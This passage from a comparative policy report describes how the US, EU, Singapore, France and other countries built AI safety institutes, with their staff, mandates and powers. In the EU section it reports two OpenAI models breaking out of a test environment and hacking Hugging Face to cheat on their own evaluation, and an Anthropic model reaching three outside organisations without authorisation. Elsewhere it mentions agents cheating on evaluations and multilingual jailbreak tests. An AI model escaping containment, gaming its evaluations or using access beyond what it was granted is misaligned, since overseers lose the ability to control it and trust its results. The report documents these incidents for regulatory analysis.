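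Most of the others came from universities and elsewhere in government, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Adam Russell had managed research programmes for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies before moving to the University of Southern California. Rob Reich was a political scientist at Stanford. Mara Quintero Campbell had helped run a Commerce bureau that funds regional economic development. Mark Latonero came from the White House science office but had earlier worked at NIST on the risk framework.

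Several of these people knew about ordinary harms. At the White House, Kelly had worked on financial regulation and on the parts of the executive order that dealt with privacy, workers and consumers. Conrad Stosz, who joined as head of policy in August, had been the main drafter of the safeguards for the government's own higher-risk uses of AI. But their experience was in writing policy, and none of the seven official biographies lists a job at an agency that enforces the law against discrimination, fraud or privacy breaches.

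Kelly told the Washington AI Network that the technical staff below the leadership came from top PhD programmes, AI laboratories and NIST itself, but she didn't say in what proportions.

### The first agreements

On 29 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1. They looked at what the models could do in biology, cyberattacks and software development. They published nothing on error rates by race or sex, which NIST's earlier AI work was best known for measuring.

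The executive order did require one thing of developers of the most powerful models, which was to tell the government that those models existed and report the results of their safety tests. Kelly explained that these reports went to a different part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Biden gave this new power over frontier developers to an existing enforcement agency, but one that deals with national security.

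### "Safety" leaves the name

Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The institute kept its name until 3 June, when Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

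The new mandate omits discrimination, privacy and the authentication of AI-generated content. Britain had dropped bias from its institute's remit less than four months earlier. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, also called for NIST to revise its existing risk framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

The center kept much of its testing work and remained inside NIST. It would still write voluntary guidelines, make agreements with companies and evaluate models for national security risks. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. MacKenzie reported the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* for an advocacy group, which saw it as the same core mission under a new name.

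That is roughly right for weapons and cyberattacks but less so for loss of control, which the British institute still studies. Lutnick's list mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in AI from hostile countries, and the fear there is of planted backdoors.

Lutnick also added work that has little to do with safety. The center was to compare American and foreign AI systems, track international competition, and help guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center. The first was supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy, and secure deployment was fourth. The center has moved some of the way from risk towards growth, the opposite of the British taskforce's course.

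### More models to test and nobody permanently in charge

On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements of their own. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings. NIST had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions.

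Officials from other agencies can take part in the evaluations. They also give regular feedback through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a group the institute set up in November 2024. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* lists its members as the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. No consumer-protection or employment agency is among them. TRAINS brings in expertise that a measurement laboratory lacks. A NIST statistician can work out how reliably a model answers questions about pathogens, but a weapons expert is needed to judge which answers matter.

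The center's leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a researcher from Anthropic, as director and removed him within days. MeriTalk cited a Washington Post report that the White House had only then realised he had worked at Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, came from the research nonprofit MITRE and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to CyberScoop.

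That autumn the center got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump began to call AI "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 mandate nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

In November, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the center still received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. It had lost staff and stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress had started asking why. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politics or the AI industry influence the center's findings, while others thought it might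 bring the center more prominence and money.

The center is small even by NIST's standards. Congress gave NIST another $45 million for AI research in 2026 (Almeida, *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*, 2026). In June, a House committee approved a bill that would write the center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but for now it exists at the commerce secretary's discretion.

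### Methods from inside and outside

The institute took most of its ways of working with outsiders from NIST. One was the consortium, a standing group of organisations that advise on the work and adopt the results. Kelly told CSIS that NIST had used such groups for decades. The institute's consortium had about 280 members by mid-2024, including AI developers, universities, health-care companies and banks. Another was to publish guidance as a draft, invite comments and revise it, as the institute did in July 2024 with its advice on preventing the misuse of advanced models. The advice covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent.

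The same month, NIST also extended its risk framework to generative AI with a supplement covering twelve kinds of risk. These include harmful bias, privacy, and information that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The supplement is probably the clearest case of NIST applying a tool made mainly for ordinary harms to a catastrophic one. But it consists mostly of considerations and procedures for organisations, and it didn't give Christiano's team a method for measuring what information about pathogens a model could provide.

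The institute looked elsewhere for that. Kelly said it drew on the defence and intelligence agencies for cyber risks, and on the homeland security, health and energy departments for biological ones. It also learned from tests the British had already run. The center was still getting tests from outside in October 2026, when Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the center. The idea for the partnership came from the company's dealings with the institute, and officials chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

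DualChem's questions have both harmless and dangerous uses, so refusing them all would be as much of a failure as answering them all. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on them. The models got about half the answers right, and the best got about two thirds. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the danger was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered.

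Scale kept the questions secret because a model that has seen a test in training can score well without having the skill. NIST's staff had withheld their test photographs from face recognition companies for much the same reason. They are doing it again in the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that grades models on withheld data, as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). It's hard to say with confidence that this is transfer, though, because schoolteachers also keep exam papers secret and Scale may have had the idea independently.

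NIST's statistical training is a better candidate. If a model solves 60 of 100 test tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could be about ten percentage points higher or lower, even if the 100 are a fair sample. A tester who reports only "60%" omits that uncertainty. A guide that NIST lists among the center's publications argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to interpret their results. Judging how far to trust a measurement is NIST's oldest work, and a laboratory could become good at it by measuring only steel.

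NIST's older work on face recognition also could not have taught its staff to catch cheating on tests, a gap that mattered more as models improved. Unlike a face recognition algorithm, an AI agent may find the answers online or exploit a flaw in the scoring. The center's staff have written about agents that cheat on evaluations.

### The regulators that stayed outside

Three federal agencies had been enforcing the law against everyday AI harms well before the institute opened. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deals with unfair and deceptive business practices, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) with lending and other financial services, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) with discrimination at work. In April 2023, they and the Justice Department's civil-rights division jointly declared that existing law applied to automated systems.

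In its best-known case, the FTC took action against one company over the kind of face recognition error that NIST had measured across the industry. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its staff followed, searched or publicly accused customers whom the software had wrongly matched. The FTC said false matches were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that Rite Aid had never checked the system's accuracy before using it. In December 2023 the company agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years.

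In 2022 the CFPB told lenders they must give people specific reasons for refusing them credit, even when the decision came from an algorithm too complex for the lender to understand. In August 2023 the EEOC reached its first settlement over automated hiring, in which iTutorGroup, which hired English tutors online, paid $365,000. The EEOC had accused the company of programming its software to reject women of 55 or over and men of 60 or over. After being rejected, one applicant had submitted the same application with a later date of birth and got an interview.

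Changing one input and watching the output is also a good way to test a frontier model. By July 2023 the FTC was investigating OpenAI, which makes such models. It demanded records about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people, and asked how the company assessed risks before releasing a model. A regulator of everyday harms was therefore using its legal powers to ask a frontier developer about safety testing months before the government had a safety institute.

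No public evidence shows that any of the three agencies helped found the institute. Its announced leaders didn't come from them, and Kelly didn't name them among the agencies whose expertise she was drawing on. She mentioned regulators mainly to explain what the institute would not do.

The administration may have had reasons unrelated to skill. The three agencies were formally independent, and Biden's executive order only encouraged such agencies to act on AI, while he could instruct the Commerce Department directly. NIST also had a mandate from Congress to work on AI standards. Companies being asked for their most valuable secrets were probably happier to share them with a laboratory than with an agency that might sue them. An FTC investigator might have been useful to Christiano's team, but nobody seems to have tested this.

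### The American case by the five markers

| Marker | Evidence | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Testing of advanced models from 2023, with discrimination, privacy and fake content also included; national security and competition from 2025 | Mostly a fresh start |
| Host organisation | NIST, which had measured bias in AI but never enforced any law against it | A measurement laboratory |
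| First staff | Technology chief from NIST; head of AI safety from OpenAI and a testing nonprofit; others from the White House and universities | A mixture of the laboratory and a fresh start |
| Methods | Consortium, draft guidance and statistics from NIST; tests of dangerous capabilities from outside | A mixture of the laboratory and a fresh start |
| Powers | None; companies give access voluntarily | A measurement laboratory, which had none to pass on |

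NIST seems to have learned to measure first and then applied that skill to bias, so it would probably have had much the same to offer the institute if it had never studied bias. Tabassi began her career there working on the quality of fingerprint images, and the face recognition tests were almost two decades old when Grother and his colleagues published their main study of racial differences. Still, part of NIST's contribution came from work on everyday harms. Tabassi is the best evidence that this work mattered, since she led a framework meant largely for such harms and then took charge of the technical programmes of a body that tests frontier models.

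Tabassi has since left. By March 2026 she was directing work on AI and emerging technology at a Washington think tank, according to Brookings' *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026).

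## The EU AI Office: an arm of a product-safety law

The EU AI Office more plausibly grew out of the regulation of ordinary harms than the British or American institute did. It enforces the AI Act, which the European Commission modelled on EU rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and it can fine companies. It also has a team that studies whether frontier models could help with biological weapons or escape human control. If experience with unsafe products helps regulators deal with frontier models, the Office is a good place to look for evidence of this.

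### Lifts, hiring software and general-purpose models

EU product-safety law puts most of the work on the manufacturer, before a product goes on sale. Lawmakers set broad requirements, such as that a lift must not go into free fall when a part fails, and standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer checks the lift against the requirements, records the results in a technical file and adds the CE mark, which lets it sell the lift anywhere in the EU. For riskier products, an independent testing body has to confirm the results. Once products are on sale, inspectors from national market surveillance authorities take them off the shelf, test them, ask for technical files and order recalls.

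In April 2021 the Commission proposed to treat AI in much the same way. The proposal mainly targeted "high-risk" uses, including hiring, lending, exams and border control. Before selling hiring software, a company would have to examine its training data for bias, measure its accuracy, make sure people could oversee it and keep a technical file. The proposal also banned a few practices outright, and nearly all of it concerned everyday harms.

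Among regulators of everyday harms, product-safety inspectors probably do the work most like a safety institute's, because the law they enforce requires tests before anyone gets hurt. But they judge a product by its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has more than one. While negotiating the AI Act, lawmakers added separate rules for such models, with stricter duties for those that pose "systemic risk", the act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

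### The decision of January 2024

The European Commission founded the Office on 24 January 2024, before the European Parliament's final vote on the AI Act. The recitals, or opening explanations, of the Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) describe AI's harms in the language of ordinary regulation, as harms to health, safety and the fundamental rights that EU law already protects. They refer to potential risks from the most advanced models but don't list any, and they don't mention biological weapons or loss of control.

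The law was mostly about everyday harms, but the Office's share of enforcement mostly concerned general-purpose models. The first task on its list was to develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating these models, especially very large ones with systemic risks. The Office would also watch for unforeseen risks from them, collect complaints and investigate possible breaches of the rules. On high-risk uses such as hiring, it would only support the national authorities.

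The Commission also told the Office to speed up the use of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness. British ministers had given their taskforce similar aims nine months earlier.

The Office belongs to the Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology (DG CONNECT), which funds digital research and drafts technology laws. Since 2023, DG CONNECT has also enforced the Digital Services Act, which makes the largest online platforms assess and reduce harms such as the spread of illegal content. DG CONNECT was mainly an industrial-policy department when the Office opened, but it had regulated platforms for about six months.

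The founding decision includes one direct link to that experience, a requirement that the Office work on model testing with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the Commission had opened in 2023 to examine platforms' algorithms. Experience in probing a video app's recommendations from outside might help with testing a chatbot. It is harder to find public evidence that the centre has contributed to the Office's tests for dangerous capabilities.

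### Four unit heads and a vacancy

Under the founding decision, the Office's officials would come from the existing staff of the Commission's DG CONNECT. The Digital Europe Programme, which funds projects in areas such as cybersecurity and supercomputing, would pay for temporary and contract staff. Kroet (2024), in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, reported a plan for about 100 staff, with 20 transferring from inside the Commission and 80 coming from elsewhere. Countries including Denmark, Finland and Sweden wanted to know more about where the money would come from.

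The core of the Office was an existing DG CONNECT directorate. Lucilla Sioli, its director for AI and digital industry, became head of the Office, according to Akin Gump's *EU Opens AI Office to Support Implementation of the AI Act* (2024). Kilian Gross, whose unit had been responsible for AI policy, took charge of regulation and compliance. Cécile Huet, who had run a unit for robotics and AI research, took charge of a unit with almost the same responsibilities.

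When the Commission announced the Office's five units in May 2024, it named heads for all of them except AI safety. That unit was to identify the systemic risks of very capable models and ways to test for and reduce them, according to Eunews (2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the post of unit head was still vacant more than a year later.

The staff who carried over knew the AI Act well, and some had helped to write it. Others had years of experience in awarding research grants. Little of their experience was in enforcement. National inspectors enforce product-safety law, and a different Commission department manages its general framework. DG CONNECT had borrowed the legal model used for toys and lifts, but it did not employ the people who had put that model into practice.

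The Office recruited for its safety unit from much the same places as Britain had. The unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. The Office also recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds in 2024. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later told Parliament that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Cybersecurity specialists deal with everyday harms, but most of them probably learned to do so in companies rather than at regulators.

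Hiring was slow. Transformer reported that advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, that recruits had to be EU citizens, and that some candidates took other jobs while waiting for an answer. At least two people left for the British institute in 2025. An appeal in European Business Review put the Office's staff at around 85 early that year, with only about 30 working on the AI Act. In June, *Answer for question E-001868/25* (Virkkunen, 2025) gave a target of 202 full-time posts by the end of the year. The Office missed that target by a wide margin.

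By July 2026 the Office had 145 staff, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The regulation and compliance unit had 34 and the AI safety unit had 38. Other counts from that year range from 36, in Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), to the "over 40" that Virkkunen gave Parliament. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

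About half of the staff therefore work outside the two units that deal most directly with the law. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page, which gives a slightly older total of more than 125 staff, lists four other units, for robotics and AI research, AI for social benefit, AI in health, and innovation policy. The compliance and safety units together have fewer people than the British institute has technical staff.

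The Office buys some of its testing expertise from contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. The contractors were to model the risks of chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and to build evaluations for them. Separate contracts would cover wider social risks and software for testing agents. Britain's taskforce had also relied on outside testers.

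### Powers over models

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Office could only discuss them with companies until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce them. Most of the large developers signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply, but Meta refused.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that escalate in steps. The Office can start by requesting technical documents, summaries of training data and other information. If the answers are insufficient, or the independent experts who advise it raise an alert, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company up to €15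 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

Neither the British nor the American institute can do any of this. The Office also polices an everyday kind of harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. By then, Britain and the United States had both removed bias from their institutes' remits.

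Lawmakers took many of these powers from older forms of regulation. Withdrawals and recalls are standard remedies for unsafe products. A company can also offer commitments that the Commission then makes legally binding, a procedure Christoph compares to one in EU competition law. These powers were developed to deal with ordinary harms, but the Office got them from a statute, and drafters can copy a recall power into a statute without any experience of carrying out recalls.

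An agency can hold such powers without having the skill to use them well. Christoph contrasts the Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act. That team had more staff, as well as years of experience in competition cases. It opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the law's main duties taking effect for the largest platforms.

### A market surveillance authority since July 2026

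In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act. The resulting amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026 and gave the Office much more responsibility for ordinary AI products.

The Office now supervises most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, the Office would supervise a hiring tool sold by OpenAI, but a national authority would supervise a similar tool that a small recruitment company built on OpenAI's model. The amendments leave several areas to national authorities, including products that already have their own safety laws, critical infrastructure, and AI used by the police, border agencies and courts.

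The Office has all the powers of a product-safety market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income until it complies. Anyone can report a suspected breach through an online tool.

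The same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Companies that make hiring or lending software now have until December 2027 to comply, and makers of products such as medical devices that contain high-risk AI have until August 2028. Since 2 December 2026, the amendments have also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

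The European sequence is therefore nearly the reverse of what the optimistic argument assumes. The Office began to enforce rules on frontier models sixteen months before anyone has to comply with the rules on hiring. If its work in one field helps with the other, its work on frontier models may at first help with everyday harms. But officials who obtain information under either the AI Act or the Digital Services Act can use it to enforce the other law only if the company agrees.

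### Requests for information, and models that were not yet for sale

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than thirty companies received them. Some of the requests concerned safety, and others copyright and transparency.

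The safety questions followed a summer of security incidents. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

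By October the EU was investigating both companies over the hacks, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), drawing on the Euronews report, says the Office had asked them for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The Office asked about security, external evaluation, and how the companies monitored the use of their models.

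Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The product-safety model is probably part of the difficulty. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and a model in a test environment may not be on the market yet. This rule makes sense for lifts, because a prototype that fails in the manufacturer's test tower can't hurt people elsewhere. But a frontier model can do damage outside the company before its release, so a law that takes effect at the point of sale may come too late.

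In November the Commission asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of Parliament urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The Office does not appear to have gone beyond requesting information by then.

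### Data protection authorities acted first

National regulators had dealt with chatbots well before the Office existed. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the maker of the companion chatbot Replika to stop processing Italian users' data. It was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable people, and found that the app had no real age check.

The Garante acted against ChatGPT on 30 March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. It said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, so the company blocked access from Italy. The Garante then listed the changes it required, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April with clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting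 to the use of personal data in training, and a question about the user's age. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company challenged the fine in court.

Other authorities followed. In April 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT. That June Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot, Bard, after the Irish authority said it hadn't received enough information about privacy. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train its Grok chatbot, and X agreed to suspend the practice. That December the board published an opinion on when developers may use personal data to train a model.

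In the Italian case, a regulator of everyday harms got a frontier developer to change its product within a month, before any safety institute existed. The authorities also learned how companies collect training data and how they react to an order. They did not examine in any of these cases whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and data protection law gives them little reason to do so.

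These cases are hard to connect to the Office. None of the early safety recruits whom Transformer named came from a data protection authority. The Garante's order may have made members of Parliament more determined to regulate general-purpose models, but they were already discussing such rules, and ChatGPT had given them plenty of other reasons.

Data protection law may have been more useful as a warning. Christoph notes that 27 national authorities enforce it and that some lack resources, which has slowed enforcement. For general-purpose models, lawmakers put the Commission in charge instead. If the problems with data protection influenced that choice, lawmakers did learn from experience with ordinary harms, but they learned not to give the job to national regulators.

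The market surveillance authorities for AI had even less to pass on to the AI Office. Member states were supposed to have them in place by August 2025, but 高 reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who their main contact would be. Europe has had inspectors for toys and machinery for decades, but many national AI authorities were barely ready when the Office began work on frontier models.

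### The European case by the five markers

| Marker | Evidence | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A law modelled on product safety, in which the Office's own first task was general-purpose models; more everyday products since July 2026 | A mixture of harm regulation and a fresh start |
| Host organisation | DG CONNECT, which funds and promotes technology and also regulates online platforms | Mainly industrial policy |
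| First staff | Officials from AI policy and research funding; safety specialists from universities, RAND, Google and the British institute | Industrial policy and a fresh start |
| Methods | Requests for documents, complaints and inspections; evaluations of models, with help from contractors | A mixture of harm regulation and a fresh start |
| Powers | Evaluations, recalls and fines, written for frontier models but based on older law; market surveillance powers over some AI products | Harm regulation, through new legislation |

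The Office resembles a harm regulator most in its powers and least in its staff. Gross comes closest to a European counterpart of NIST's Elham Tabassi. His unit had worked on a law aimed mainly at everyday harms, and he then took charge of regulation and compliance at an Office that also polices frontier models. But he brought experience of making rules, and the Office has been enforcing them on frontier developers only since August 2026.

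## Institutes in other countries: existing bodies with a new task

Most governments that followed Britain gave the job of testing advanced AI to existing organisations. Singapore chose a university research centre, and France linked four public bodies. Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia set up institutes inside older agencies or ministries. Some of these organisations had dealt with everyday harms for years, so that experience was at least available when the new work began.

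### Singapore: from data privacy to chatbots and agents

Singapore launched the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in June 2022, almost six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the National Research Foundation provided S$50 million (about US$37 million). Its subject was "trust technologies". The main examples in IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) are methods for analysing data without exposing private information and methods for checking that an AI system performs as expected. The centre was also to help firms turn research into products and to train 100 specialists.

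Around the same time, Singapore launched AI Verify, a voluntary toolkit that companies could use to test their AI systems and show customers the results. Ten companies had tried an early version.

IMDA designated the Digital Trust Centre as Singapore's AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). According to the institute's *About Us*, its task is to drive "Singapore's AI evaluation and testing work" and help fill gaps in the science of AI safety. IMDA shares the technical work, sets policy and deals with other governments. The only funding the institute mentions is the 2022 grant.

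IMDA is partly a harm regulator and partly responsible for building up the digital economy. It regulates telecoms and media companies to protect consumers, and it includes the Personal Data Protection Commission, which enforces Singapore's privacy law. Apart from the EU's AI Office, no other safety institute covered here has a lead agency that polices consumer harms in this way.

The earlier work shaped the institute's tests. The institute's main tool, Moonshot, came from the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA had set up in 2023 to develop A.I. Verify. Wan Sie Lee, an IMDA official who had worked on A.I. Verify, co-wrote the reports on two large tests that the institute led with partners abroad.

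In February 2025 one of these tests examined whether models' safeguards hold up in ten languages. The partners translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. Some were harmless, while others asked for private information or for help with things like money laundering. Singapore ran them on two models whose weights anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged each answer, and human annotators then checked its judgments. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

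The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. The institute also studies emotional dependence on AI, and it still tests for bias, which Britain and the United States have dropped. Its published priorities don't include biological weapons or loss of control.

The language results could still matter for catastrophic risks. If a model's refusals weaken in Kiswahili for questions about tax evasion, they may also weaken for questions about pathogens, but this exercise did not test that.

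The institute's work on AI agents is even closer to the centre's original interest in data. The institute and its South Korean counterpart gave agents 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up accounts for a new employee. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the 2026 report on this work, focuses on leaks that happen when nobody is attacking the system. An agent might fail to recognise a password as sensitive, or send internal information to an outsider.

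It is less clear how much IMDA's regulatory side contributed. A.I. Verify was a service to companies, closer to industrial policy than to enforcement, and there is no public evidence that privacy investigators worked on the institute's tests. TechNode Global reported that in 2026 IMDA, the institute and Microsoft agreed to explore a framework for trusted access to frontier models, which suggests that Singapore lacked the regular early access that British and American testers had.

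### France: four members and no new body

France opened its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, ten days before it hosted an international AI summit in Paris. According to Campus France, the government brought four public bodies together without creating a new legal structure, so the staff presumably still work for those bodies. INESIA's tasks are to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, secure advanced models, and support regulation.

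The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which reports to the prime minister, leads the French institute together with the Directorate General for Enterprise, which promotes French industry. At the launch, Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, said the institute would help people "use AI in confidence", InDiplomacy reported.

The members brought quite different experience:

- **LNE**, the national metrology and testing laboratory, is roughly the French NIST. LNE (2025) had been measuring the performance of AI for more than 15 years, with over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics. It also tests everyday products such as toys, but it does not enforce the law.
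- **Inria**, the national institute for computer science, brought researchers and evaluation methods.
- **ANSSI**, the national cybersecurity agency, defends critical computer systems and helps victims of major attacks. It is also a regulator of cybersecurity organisations, products and services, a role that ANSSI (2026) lists among its five missions.
- **PEReN**, a government team of data scientists, provides technical analysis for enforcement authorities, according to Glacis' *France’s Implementation Status*. It can examine a platform's algorithm for a regulator that doesn't have the programmers to do so.

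PEReN gives INESIA an unusually direct link to the regulation of ordinary harms, because PEReN's staff already work on regulators' technical problems. But INESIA does not include most of the regulators PEReN helps. The data protection authority, CNIL, is not a member, although a week after the launch it co-signed a paper from ANSSI on the cyber risks of AI systems, along with INESIA's other three members. The government may have left CNIL out to keep the institute small, or because companies would be wary of a body that could fine them.

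INESIA's published work is still modest. The institute has contributed to joint tests with other countries, and in 2026 it wrote advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power or expertise. It recommends that they first decide who will use a test's results and what those results could change, then start with light tests and run more thorough ones only if the light tests find something.

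Neither Singapore nor France made a fresh start.

| Marker | Singapore | France |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Testing of advanced AI, added to research on privacy and trust | Reliability and security of models, plus support for regulation |
| Host organisation | A university centre, under an agency that both promotes and regulates technology | Four existing bodies, led by national-security and industry offices |
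| First staff | Mainly the research centre and IMDA | The four members |
| Methods | IMDA's testing tools, extended to chatbots and agents | Laboratory testing, cybersecurity and computer science |
| Powers | None of its own, though IMDA can enforce telecoms, media and privacy law | None of its own, though ANSSI regulates cybersecurity |

### Japan, Canada, South Korea, India and Australia

Japan's institute opened in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues place it under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which advises the cabinet, but its office is at the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The agency, a public body overseen by the economy ministry, advises organisations on cybersecurity and runs the national exams for IT engineers. The institute's first director, Akiko Murakami, had been chief data officer at an insurance company.

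| Country | Start | Host and its earlier work | Main task | Published funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency: cybersecurity and IT skills | Methods and standards for evaluating AI safety | Unclear in 2024 |
| Canada | November 2024 | The industry department, working with public research bodies | Research on the risks of advanced AI and ways to reduce them | C$50 million |
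| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute: state-funded engineering research | Evaluation, safety research and international cooperation | No separate figure |
| India | Announced January 2025 | The IT ministry's programme for developing AI, with universities as partners | Safety research suited to Indian languages and conditions | No separate figure |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | The industry department | Testing advanced AI and advising government, including regulators | A$29.9 million |

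Most of these hosts promote industry or do research, and none is mainly an enforcement agency. The institutes therefore probably inherited engineers and relationships with companies rather than experience investigating harm.

An existing laboratory can do much of a safety institute's work before it has the name. Australia, for example, had been testing models for some time before it had an institute. Researchers from its national science agency, CSIRO, took part in the language tests of February 2025, and Australia ran some of them itself. Canada already had an institute by then, but its recorded contribution was translation, checking and analysis.

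### The "first wave" since 2024

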